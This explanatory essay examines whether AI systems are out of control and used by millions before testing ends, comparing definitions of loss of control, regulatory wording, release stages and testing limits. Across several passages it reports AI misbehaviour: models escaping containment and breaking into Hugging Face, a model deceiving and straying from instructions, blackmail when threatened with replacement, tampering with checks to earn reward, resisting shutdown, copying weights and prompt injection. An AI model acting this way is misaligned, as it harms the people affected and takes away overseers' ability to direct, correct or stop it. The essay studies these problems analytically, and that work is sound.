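# Whether AI systems are out of control and in use by millions before their testing is finished

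## The claim and what is needed to judge it

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language, on 30 November 2022. Since then, OpenAI and rivals including Google, Meta and Anthropic have released increasingly capable AI systems every few months. Throughout this period, critics have complained that the systems are out of control and that the companies release them to millions of people while still testing them. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, made a version of this complaint to the New York City Council in October 2026. He said the companies "move fast, break things, fix them later", an approach he considered suitable for a photo-sharing app but not for this technology (*'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, The Korea Times, 2026).

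The complaint combines three claims. The first is that the people responsible for an AI system cannot reliably predict, direct, stop or correct what it does. The second is that very large numbers of people already use the system. The third is that the developer has not finished testing how it behaves.

Any one of these three conditions can be true while the other two are false. A spam filter that sorts mail for a hundred million people, has passed every check its maker planned, and can only move messages into a folder meets only the condition of wide use. A new model that has obeyed instructions so far and runs only on its company's own computers, out of customers' reach, meets only the condition of unfinished testing, as any careful developer's product does for a time. The Polish broadcaster TVN24, relaying the *Wall Street Journal* in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*,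 reported a real case of poor control from the autumn of 2026. OpenAI dropped the planned debut of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model strayed too often from its instructions, tended to deceive, did not always disclose its steps and sometimes used outside tools even when that was risky. The company released a cheaper model that followed instructions better. OpenAI had discovered Astra's poor control in time, so the model never reached millions of users.

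The complaint succeeds only if all three claims are true of the same system, and the easiest mistake is to combine claims about different ones. In November 2026 the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. They were describing unreleased models. Business Today's *Stop training new models* says these are reportedly far more capable than anything the public can use, and that researchers have not found reliable ways to control them in internal tests. ChatGPT's user count measures the use of a released system, so it can't be combined with this testimony to support the complaint.

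The companies may still be at fault, since keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, as Anthropic itself told Axios. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a contained environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. But a complaint about what companies build and run internally needs different evidence from a complaint about what they release to the public.

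### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "out of control" is probably common in this debate largely because of an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter, which more than 31,000 people have signed, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

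In the Institute's letter, "out-of-control" describes the laboratories' "race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds". News outlets at first used the phrase the same way, as in WGBH's headline *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023). The Institute wrote in a separate clause that no one, including the systems' creators, can "understand, predict, or reliably control" them.

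The difference matters because the two claims need different evidence and have different remedies. A race is out of control when no company can slow down because the others will not. The evidence would be release dates, spending, and what happened to firms that tried to wait. The remedy is an agreement or a law. The Institute asked for a public and verifiable pause by all the main laboratories, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. Whether a system is out of control depends on how it behaves, which can be judged from test results, logs and incidents. Either problem can exist without the other. Two states can run an arms race with missiles they fully control, and a laboratory with no competitors could build a system it was unable to control.

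The word "reliably" also makes the clause about the systems weaker than it sounds. A car whose brakes fail once in a thousand stops is not reliably under its driver's control, but on most days nobody would call it out of control. The Institute also did not ask anyone to withdraw a product. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, says the pause would not affect systems already on the market. The Institute's demand on testing applied to systems not yet built, which developers should go ahead with only once they had well-justified confidence that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable.

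By 2026, the phrase "out of control" had come to refer to the AI systems rather than the race to build them. After OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each admitted that one of their models had gone rogue, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of all three that almost every day brought a new story of companies losing control of their AI agents (TechSpot, *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development*, 2026). His demand, "Stop building machines that humans cannot control," did not include the qualifier "reliably."

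Politicians who share the alarm do not all agree on what to do. In the reactions that Mills (2026) collected in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, Senator Mark Kelly asked for safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, which would mainly address a failure of testing. Sanders asked for a halt to advanced development, which makes sense if one thinks no amount of testing will bring the systems under control.

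The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about advanced AI, takes a position close to Sanders's but words it more carefully. The title of its 2026 memo, *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, allows for some control. MIRI presents today's misbehaviour as an early indicator of how hard the technology is to control, and its gravest prediction is about superintelligent machines, which do not yet exist.

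### Trained, not programmed

MIRI starts from the point, which hardly anyone in the field disputes, that developers "grow" modern AI through automated processes rather than write it by hand. The whole question of testing depends on this.

In an ordinary program a person writes the rules. If a shop's software refuses refunds above 500 dollars, there is a line of code with that number in it, and an engineer can find the line, read it and change it. A language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, is a very long mathematical formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, which engineers call weights. Nobody chooses their values. At the start of training they are random. The training program then feeds in a stretch of text, the formula gives a probability to every possible next piece of text (a word or part of one), and the program scores the result:

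loss = −log(probability given to the piece that actually came next)

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.7 if the right piece was given a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was given 0.01. For each weight, the program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. It moves all the weights slightly in those directions, then repeats this with the next stretch of text, over trillions of pieces.

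The model this produces can continue almost any text, including text that no company would want to publish. Developers therefore train it further, partly on examples of answers they approve of and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly and the training program adjusts its weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. But the reward is only an imperfect measure of what the developers want. If a model is rewarded when its software passes a set of checks, it can earn the reward by writing good software or by tampering with the checks. If the tampering goes unnoticed, training strengthens both habits. As models become more capable, they can also become better at finding such shortcuts, and Business Today's account includes cases where getting a higher score meant bypassing a safety restriction.

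No one at any stage writes down what the model will do when a worried user asks about her medication. The answer depends on billions of weights at once, and researchers can so far interpret only fragments of what those weights encode. A developer therefore has to run the model to find out how it behaves. One run is not enough, since chat systems usually pick each next piece of text partly at random, and the same question can get different answers. The developer has to measure a failure rate, which is the share of uses in which the system does some specified wrong thing. Because further training changes the weights again, fixing one behaviour can change others, so the developer has to repeat the measurement after each fix.

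None of this makes a model uncontrollable. Nobody writes a guide dog's behaviour line by line either, yet blind people trust guide dogs in traffic after the dogs have had long training and many trials. The trials are needed because nobody could certify a dog by examining its brain.

### Model, system and agent

"AI" can mean a model, a system or an agent, and people who make this complaint often don't distinguish between them. A model is the trained network alone, which turns an input into an output. A system is what people use, which combines a model with the company's standing instructions, filters, tools and the product around it. An agent is a system that uses tools, such as a browser, to take a series of actions towards a goal.

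A case in MIRI's memo shows why the first two need separate names. The company xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said he had adjusted the standing instructions without success and complained that the problem was in the underlying model. A company can rewrite an instruction in an afternoon, but to change the model it has to train it again, with uncertain results.

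A computer carries out an agent's output as commands, whereas a person reads a chatbot's text and decides what to do. OpenAI's "dots", introduced in September 2026, are always on and act without waiting for a request, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Each has its own remote computer for browsing. With permission it can sign in to the user's accounts on websites, and it can pay for purchases, though the user has to confirm every payment. This confirmation is a feature of the system, so it should hold whatever the model inside produces, provided the surrounding software works. That is one reason an unpredictable model does not automatically make an uncontrolled product.

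Developers run three main kinds of tests. Ability tests measure the most a model can do, such as whether it can break into a practice computer set up by the testers. Misbehaviour tests put a model in a situation designed to tempt it into misbehaving and record what it does. Lynch and colleagues (2025), whom MIRI quotes, threatened models with replacement and found that some resorted to blackmail. Safeguard tests measure whether training, filters and access limits still work when people try to get past them.

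A developer can be done with one kind and barely started on another, so "still testing" is not yet a specific accusation. It is also unclear what would count as finishing. In a Senate speech on 2 December 2026, reported in IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, Sanders complained that AI escapes the scrutiny that unsafe toys and contaminated restaurants would meet. Toy makers can check a toy before sale against a fairly short list of hazards, such as sharp edges, loose parts and poisonous paint. Health inspectors return to a restaurant for as long as it serves food, and their visits don't show that it opened too early. An AI system that will attempt to answer any question can't be checked against a short list, so testing it is more like inspecting a restaurant, but that doesn't excuse releasing it untested.

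### How many people use these systems

The claim that millions of people use AI systems is easy to judge. OpenAI said at a press briefing on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying customers. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), lists the company's earlier weekly figures: 100 million in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. Weekly use therefore grew twelvefold in about three years. Google reported a billion monthly users for its Gemini app in August 2026, and Meta reported more than a billion for its assistant in autumn 2025. TVN24 rightly warns against comparing monthly counts with weekly ones.

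The companies report these figures themselves, and they count a person who asks one question a week the same as one who works with the system all day. But the figures would have to be several hundred times too high for "millions" to be false.

Even a small failure rate can also produce many failures when a system has many users. If 1.2 billion people each asked one question a week, and a system gave a dangerous answer to one question in a million, it would give 1,200 dangerous answers every week.

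The 1.2 billion figure counts users of ChatGPT, a product that has contained many models over the years, and most of that use is probably conversation. Dots are available to a much smaller group of paying customers. OpenAI has opened them to subscribers on the 20-dollar monthly plan and switched them on by default for enterprise customers. Mediasat notes that OpenAI has not said whether people without a subscription will get them. Millions of people certainly use AI chatbots. It is plausible that millions already use always-on agents, but the 1.2 billion figure does not establish it.

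## What it means for an AI system to be under control or out of it

It is harder to establish whether AI systems are out of control than whether millions of people use them, because people who use the phrase "out of control" don't agree on what would make it true. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models, searched the literature for a definition of "loss of control" that officials could act on, but found none. They didn't find a usable definition in older industries either. In aviation, the term can mean that an aircraft has strayed from its intended flight path, or that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, or the loss of a licensed radioactive source.

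Definitions of losing control of an AI system vary widely. Some cover an assistant that goes slightly beyond its instructions, while others cover only a system that nobody has a clear way to bring back under control. People who agree on the facts of an incident can therefore disagree about whether anyone lost control.

### Four kinds of control

In the broadest sense, one party controls another if it can get the other to bring about what it wants, which is roughly the definition in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021). This definition doesn't specify how much of its own judgement the obeying party may add. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) distinguished four possibilities using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

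Under explicit control, a self-driving car takes a passenger's order to stop literally and brakes immediately, even in the fast lane of a motorway. Under implicit control, it applies common sense and stops at the first safe place. Under what Yampolskiy calls aligned control, it also works out why the passenger wants to stop, and drives on to a service station if she seems to need a toilet. Under delegated control, it decides for itself what is best for her in the long run and acts on that without waiting for an order.

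*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) renames aligned control "intention-based" because "alignment" already has a wider meaning in the field. It defines loss of control as a failure of implicit or intention-based control. It leaves out the two extremes because a car that always obeyed literally would be dangerous, and one that always decided for itself would no longer be following anyone. Under this definition, a system can delay carrying out an order and still be under control, as when the car drives on for twenty seconds until it reaches the hard shoulder.

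The definition is weak because implicit and intention-based control both require the machine to infer what a person wants, and it will sometimes be wrong. If the car took the passenger to a toilet when she wanted to photograph the sunset, it failed to follow her intention. If that counts as a loss of control, so does every misunderstanding, and the term stops being useful.

Yampolskiy concludes that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. He chooses to analyse what he considers the likely worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases for later work. He also grants that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable. The chatbots and agents of 2026 lie somewhere between the two, so his argument doesn't settle whether they are under control.

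### When nobody can get control back

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control much more narrowly, as one or more general-purpose systems ending up "outside of anyone's control", with no clear way to regain it.

The word "anyone's" excludes a stolen system that obeys the thief, because the thief controls it. The second half of the definition excludes an agent that breaks its rules until an engineer switches it off. The definition doesn't require damage. The panel's earlier *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that even an irreversible loss of control over some systems is not necessarily catastrophic. An example of such a loss would be a program that endlessly copied itself from computer to computer and did nothing else.

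The 2025 report distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, the system behaves in ways that undermine human control, whether or not somebody designed or instructed it to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a system with the wrong goals might conceal undesirable actions or resist shutdown. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems whose decisions are too fast, opaque or complex for anyone to oversee meaningfully. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* names competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems' decisions as reasons people would let this happen.

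A bank officer might have to decide on 400 loan recommendations from a software system every day. If the software is right nearly every time she checks, and her colleagues get through their piles faster, she may be approving everything without reading it after a few months. She could still refuse a loan, and the software would never have disobeyed her, but she would no longer control the lending. Researchers have mostly studied active loss of control that nobody intended, which is probably also what most readers picture when a headline says AI is out of control.

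Other authors drop the condition that control can't be regained. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), writing for emergency planners in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. If an agent blacked out a city for a day before engineers shut it down, that would be a loss of control under their definition but not under the 2025 report's.

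### Three degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues respond to this disagreement by replacing the single threshold with a scale. They rank events by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). The mildest degree, a deviation, causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps with heavy losses. Strict loss of control is permanent and has the most severe consequences possible, such as human extinction.

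They derived these degrees by plotting twelve concrete scenarios from the literature on a graph, using economic damage as a proxy for both severity and persistence. They set the line between deviation and bounded loss at the level of economic damage that the US government uses to identify national-level events in its Strategic National Risk Assessment. They say none of the boundaries is exact.

Money seems a poor measure of persistence. The program that copies itself forever and does nothing else would cost little and never end, and the scale has no obvious place for it. But the scale does address a real problem. The worry behind it is that if people call every wayward agent a loss of control, officials will have stopped listening by the time a serious case arrives. It probably helps that the name of the mildest degree doesn't contain the words "loss of control".

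### What laws and agencies say

Lawmakers have had to define loss of control without an agreed definition. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies it covers to assess and reduce the risk of loss of control. The Code attributes this risk to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The possible sources it lists include deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to changes in its goals.

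The Code's wording is about an ability rather than an event, so a company that had no way to shut down its model would have lost control of it even while the model behaved perfectly. The loss doesn't have to be permanent, which Stix and colleagues identify as a main difference from the *International AI Safety Report*. The wording covers the model but not the system around it, whose safeguards may still work when the model misbehaves.

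Stix and colleagues report that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report. A US federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has the widest wording. It lists several kinds of behaviour, joined by "or", and the first is an AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming by human designers or operators". Read literally, that covers a chatbot that once answered in French after its operator told it to answer in English. The last item mentions harm to humanity, so a court might read the whole list more narrowly.

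The most detailed official definition is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices. NIST, NSA and CISA, the American agencies responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, published it on 16 October 2026. They write "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use that term, so the label alone does not imply that a system is cleverer than people.

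An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or ensure human oversight. For example, if an agent assigned to compare the prices of industrial boilers buys one for a significant sum, that is a control incident, even if nobody had explicitly forbidden purchases and the price was good. An incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the organisation. If the agent had filled in the order form but crashed before submitting it, that would probably be an "SI control near-miss", an occurrence that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

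The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's network without orders. But an agent that moves machinery or money without authorisation may cause a control incident without a break-in.

An action counts as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. In prompt injection, a common attack on agents, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email that the agent will read. If the agent obeys them, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. They do the same for a model with a backdoor, a hidden weakness planted on purpose. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review reduce the test to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

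In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company calls this exclusion a blind spot. An agent that deletes a firm's records does the same damage whether it acted on its own or followed instructions in a stranger's email. The agencies' choice still makes sense if the purpose is to find causes. A developer who wants to know whether its training produced an agent that breaks rules unprompted would learn little from a count that included every successful attack. The two problems also have different remedies. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans that might cover the excluded cases elsewhere. One part of NIST's general guidance would address cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would address misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

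In the ordinary sense of "control", an operator is not in control of an agent that takes orders from a stranger's web page. So operators might not be in control of their agents even if the number of control incidents fell to zero.

### Control is not the same as good behaviour

How well a system behaves doesn't show whether people control it. Control is most easily confused with alignment, which means that a system's goals and habits match what people intend. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that controllability should be a safety goal of its own, answers the objection that an uncontrollable system is simply one its makers haven't finished aligning. It argues that alignment shapes what a system does by default, while people need control when that default is insufficient, disputed or unsafe. A model can follow people's preferences in ordinary use and still fail to obey a stop signal.

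The argument seems right, for the same reason that a good driver still needs brakes. A system can also be misaligned but still under control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. Nobody had intended it to say such things, but he could close the window. Control also has drawbacks. *Position* lists several, including excessive refusals, needless human intervention and disputes over who has the authority to interrupt a system.

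Misuse is a different problem. A system that writes fraudulent emails for a fraudster is under the fraudster's control. If the developer had forbidden such emails and the fraudster found a way round the ban, some control passed from the developer to the fraudster. *Impossibility Results in AI* argues more generally that control is not enough for safety, because people often make unsafe choices themselves.

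Reliability is easily confused with control. A chatbot that gets one sum in fifty wrong is unreliable, but its users can still direct it and switch it off. Unreliability becomes a control problem when a system sometimes fails to obey its limits, so an agent that ignores one stop order in fifty is out of control some of the time.

People can control a system without understanding it completely or predicting everything it does. Blind people trust guide dogs without fully understanding them. A casino cannot predict a single spin of its roulette wheel, but it controls the game because the ball can only land on one of 37 numbers, the manager knows how often each comes up, and the staff can close the table. Limits also matter for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies three features of a system's surroundings that affect the risk of losing control: how critical the processes it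 touches are, what resources and channels it can access, and which actions it has permission to take. An agent with access to rented computing power may have an opportunity to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. Agents with broad permissions differ from roulette because nobody can list everything an agent with a browser and a bank card might do.

### Who has to be in control

So far, this section has used "control" to mean control of the machine. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that people really care about control of their own affairs, and that writers on the subject rarely define control before discussing its loss. They define being in control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must be plausible, so people don't lack control just because they can't travel faster than light. The goals also can't be certain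 to happen anyway, so humanity doesn't control the sunrise. Because the achievement must be reliable, winning the lottery by luck doesn't count as control.

On this account, being in control has four requirements. A school that wants to get its pupils home by bus, for example, must be able to choose that goal and change it, such as when snow closes the roads. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, so it must know where the buses are, choose a route and reach the drivers. It needs enough capacity, such as a spare bus, to cope with whatever gets in the way. Finally, the parts of the system have to work toward the same goal, which they won't if the bus company earns more by taking longer routes.

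AI can damage any of these without gaining control of anything. The paper gives the example of courts that receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can deal with. It also stresses that control is relative. One has to say who is in control and at what level, because a person can lose control of a small matter and keep control of the larger one.

This definition is very broad. The paper accepts that loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time and needs nothing like superintelligence. For example, under this definition a town whose buses never come has lost control of its transport, whether or not a computer wrote the timetable. The definition therefore helps little in deciding whether a particular AI system is out of control, but the question of who is in control applies to every definition above.

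These definitions mostly require that people be able to predict, direct, observe, stop and correct a particular system. The EU Code lists three of these abilities as "direct", "shut down" and "modify". The control loop that Chin and colleagues describe depends on observing, and prediction matters because people have to decide what to let an agent do before it does it.

No single party needs all five. The developer is best placed to predict failures, since it can run a model many thousands of times before anyone else sees it. It needs to know which kinds of failure occur and roughly how often. An operator, such as a bank that builds the model into its own app, needs the same knowledge about its own customers and permissions, which the developer may never have tested. A user mostly needs to know which answers to check.

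Direction is more complicated because the developer, operator and user can all give orders, and those orders can conflict. A customer should be able to tell the bank's assistant to answer in Polish, but not to open a stranger's account. When the assistant refuses to open the account, the customer has failed to direct it because it is following the bank's orders instead.

To observe an agent, the operator needs records that the agent cannot alter. A state needs to be able to find out what happened after a serious incident, which is the purpose of reporting duties such as California's, but it does not need to read everyone's conversations. The power to stop a system is also divided. A user can stop one task, an operator can stop its whole service, and a developer can stop every copy on its own servers, while a state normally has to order one of them to act.

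Most of the definitions leave out the need to stop an AI system in time. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military uses, proposes that accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain a system's consequential unauthorised actions within the time the mission requires. The author imagines an operator suspending a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but a second agent, working through a separate service, keeps redirecting them until it is too late to cancel. The author adds that nobody has to prove the machine meant to defy anyone. This seems right for all five abilities, since the operator is equally helpless whatever the cause.

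Of the kinds of control, the ability to correct an AI system is the least evenly shared. An operator can rewrite the instructions it gives the model or withdraw a permission, but only someone who holds the weights can retrain the model. Users can usually only complain or stop using the system.

### Five invented cases

Five cases show how far apart the definitions are:

- A lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, and it invents a court case that never took place.
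- A user talks a chatbot into writing something that its developer trained it to refuse.
- An agent with orders to tidy one folder starts deleting the company's archive. An employee stops it within a minute and restores the files from a backup.
- A developer publishes a model's weights and later regrets it. Thousands of people have copies, which obey whoever holds them, and nobody can call them back.
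- A hospital uses an AI system to assign its beds. The system follows every instruction, but the staff who used to do the job have left, nobody can follow its reasoning any longer, and the wards would come to a halt without it.

| Case | *International AI Safety Report* | Stix and colleagues | EU Code of Practice | NIST, NSA and CISA | Chin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented court case | No | Deviation at most | No | No, the chatbot broke no limit on its task | Minor loss for the lawyer, if it happens often |
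| Chatbot tricked by a user | No, the user is in control | Deviation at most, unless great harm follows | Arguable, if the developer's directions often fail | No, the user instructed it | The developer loses control and the user gains it |
| Deleted archive | No, the employee regained control | Deviation | Probably not, since the shutdown worked | Yes, if the deletion was significant | Brief loss at a low level |
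| Copies nobody can recall | No, each copy has a holder who controls it | Depends on the harm | Unclear, since the holders can shut the copies down and the developer can't | No, unless a copy acts uninstructed | The developer has lost control and the holders have not |
| Indispensable bed system | Possibly, as passive loss | Outside their scope | Formally no | No | Partial loss for the hospital |

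The verdicts depend on interpreting definitions that weren't written with these cases in mind, and some could go the other way, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on any one of them. The definitions come closest to agreeing on the invented court case, which hardly anyone would call more than a mistake. The deleted archive is the only clear control incident for the American agencies, but for the *International AI Safety Report* it isn't a loss of control at all. A newspaper's report that an AI agent had caused a control incident and an expert's reply that nobody had lost control could therefore both be true.

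The definitions disagree about whether the copied model is out of control because the EU Code refers to "humans" without specifying which ones. The developer can no longer modify or shut down the copies, and no state could easily do so if they turned out to be dangerous. Each copy on its own is still about as controllable as the original, but control over the whole set was lost when the developer published the model, without any misbehaviour by the model.

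Even the five abilities give an incomplete answer for the hospital's system. The staff can direct it, watch what it does and switch it off, but they could hardly predict or correct decisions they no longer understand. Stix and colleagues leave the gradual disempowerment of people out of their scale because they consider it too uncertain. The passive form of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report* fits better, because nobody can follow the system's reasoning any more. Chin and colleagues would ask whether the hospital can still change its decision. The hospital meets one half of their definition of control because it gets its beds filled every night. But it can no longer decide to fill them any other way, at least until it has hired and trained people to do the job, and until then the off switch is of little practical use.

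## What counts as release, and how much testing comes before it

AI companies mostly release models in steps, and the same model can be at several steps at once. People who complain about unfinished testing treat release as a single moment, with the tests before it and millions of users after it. Whether a company finished its tests in time depends on which step counts as the release.

### From training to open weights

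A model is in training while its weights are still changing. It may have access to outside systems during training, because some reinforcement learning tasks give it tools.

Internal deployment starts when the developer's own staff or agents begin using the model, for instance on the company's code. In a limited preview, the developer gives access to a few outside organisations it has chosen. A general release opens the system to anyone who signs up, sometimes for a fee. Publishing open weights goes furthest, because anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards.

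The steps of release differ in how many people the model can affect and how easily the developer can withdraw it. A developer can end a preview with a few phone calls. It can also switch off a product that millions of people use, though many of them will depend on it by then. It can't recall published weights.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how the steps overlap. A limited set of organisations got access on 3 September 2026, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's staff were already using the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, said that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced hacking abilities at first, and that a large training run for future versions had restarted on 28 August.

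Astra was available to some people that day but not yet to others, and not for every purpose. Since the complaint is about millions of people, the step that matters most is general release. A test that a company finishes during a small preview is still finished before nearly all users get access.

### Harm before release

In January 2025, METR, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The paper contrasts AI models with ordinary products. Testing cars for crash safety and toys for choking hazards before sale is early enough, because the main risk falls on the buyer. But a powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it while it is still inside the company.

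METR describes three ways this could happen. Thieves could steal the weights and use the model. An employee could misuse the model without the public or the government knowing it existed. Or agents built on the model could pursue goals nobody gave them, for example by sabotaging research or copying their own weights to outside computers. METR adds that training is harder to undo than use. A company that stops using a model ends the risks of using it, but thieves can steal the weights for as long as the files exist.

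Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, lets its engineers use it from February, tests it in May and plans to release it in June. The test can protect the public from June onwards, but it has no effect on what the engineers or their agents do between February and May. If the model fails, the company may cancel the release and keep using the model internally, which leaves all three of METR's risks in place. A strict check at release might give a company a reason to use its most capable models only internally for longer.

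METR therefore asks companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast those abilities before training. It also wants them to secure the weights, monitor internal use, protect whistleblowers and tell the public how they manage the risks of unreleased models. METR accepts that disclosure can conflict with security, since thieves are less likely to target a model they don't know about. It still wants companies to run pre-release tests, which it considers probably necessary but not sufficient.

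The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during a test, and one of the models involved was an unreleased OpenAI model. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the event to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people on the ground. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, went further, writing that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

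Hobbhahn's remark applies to the harm he has in mind, a capable model acting against its developer's wishes, but not to fraud, bad medical advice or help for amateur bomb-makers. That is because those harms mostly require outside users, and METR itself acknowledges that a check before release can prevent many of them. The two kinds of harm need separate checks at different times.

After the July break-in, OpenAI introduced something close to the earlier check that METR had asked for a year and a half before. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block a model from internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before more staff can use it as a coding agent. OpenAI sets and marks these tests itself. Monitoring software looks for misbehaviour whenever Astra uses tools, including during training, and alerts people who can stop the work.

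### Three meanings of "still testing"

A critic who says that a company is still testing a released system might mean that the company didn't finish its planned tests, that it is using the public to find out something it doesn't know, or only that it monitors the system after release. Only the first two are much of an accusation, and each of the three claims needs its own evidence.

Showing that planned tests were unfinished at release requires either a list of tests dated before the release with results dated after it, or a statement from a tester who ran out of time. Tests thought of only after the release don't count. Similarly, a drug company that starts a new trial because doctors have reported an unexpected rash hasn't necessarily left its original trials unfinished.

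An experiment on the public is harder to prove because it depends on why the company released the system. The evidence would be a question the company had to answer to know whether the release was safe, but left users to answer by using the product. Internal memos might show this, or a safety argument might have a gap that only data from real use could fill.

Routine monitoring and an experiment look much the same from outside, since in both cases the company collects and studies records of use. It is monitoring if the company had already judged the system safe enough before release and could point to results, and an experiment if the company was relying on the release to find out. The answer may well differ from one harm to another, so a single release can be both.

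The boundary is also blurred because users of one model supply tests for the next. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from difficult conversations with its earlier models, and it tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users reported an error. A person who told ChatGPT in spring that it had the wrong date for a battle may have contributed a test question for Astra. In that sense, OpenAI keeps testing ChatGPT even if it finishes testing each model used in it.

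### How much time and access testers get

Some outside testers complain that developers now give them far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026. Axios doesn't identify the testers or the developers, so it's hard to know how common such short periods are.

According to the article, researchers also often share one connection to the model with other testers, and the developer caps how much they can use it. For example, if a tester's plan needs 20,000 runs and the cap allows 2,000 a day, the plan takes ten days. A tester who gets four days can finish only 40 per cent of it.

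Good tests are also getting more expensive. Many models now do so well on routine hacking tests that the scores barely distinguish them. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, to build a harder version of one popular test, using serious software flaws that nobody has published. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, and that the Russian and North Korean governments push up the price.

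Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, says the testing periods are short and access is limited because companies let testers in voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". A tester who publishes a harsh report might not get access to the next model. The article gives no example of a company punishing a tester like this, but a tester wouldn't need one to be careful.

A short test can still include many trials, because computers can run thousands side by side. Apollo Research had Astra for three days, and in one simulated research task it ran the model 10,000 times under ordinary conditions and another 20,000 times with a warning about the harm that false data would do. But three days gives testers little time to notice something strange, work out what might explain it and design a new test to find out. Apollo gave the short testing period as one reason why the low rates of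 misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence about Astra either way.

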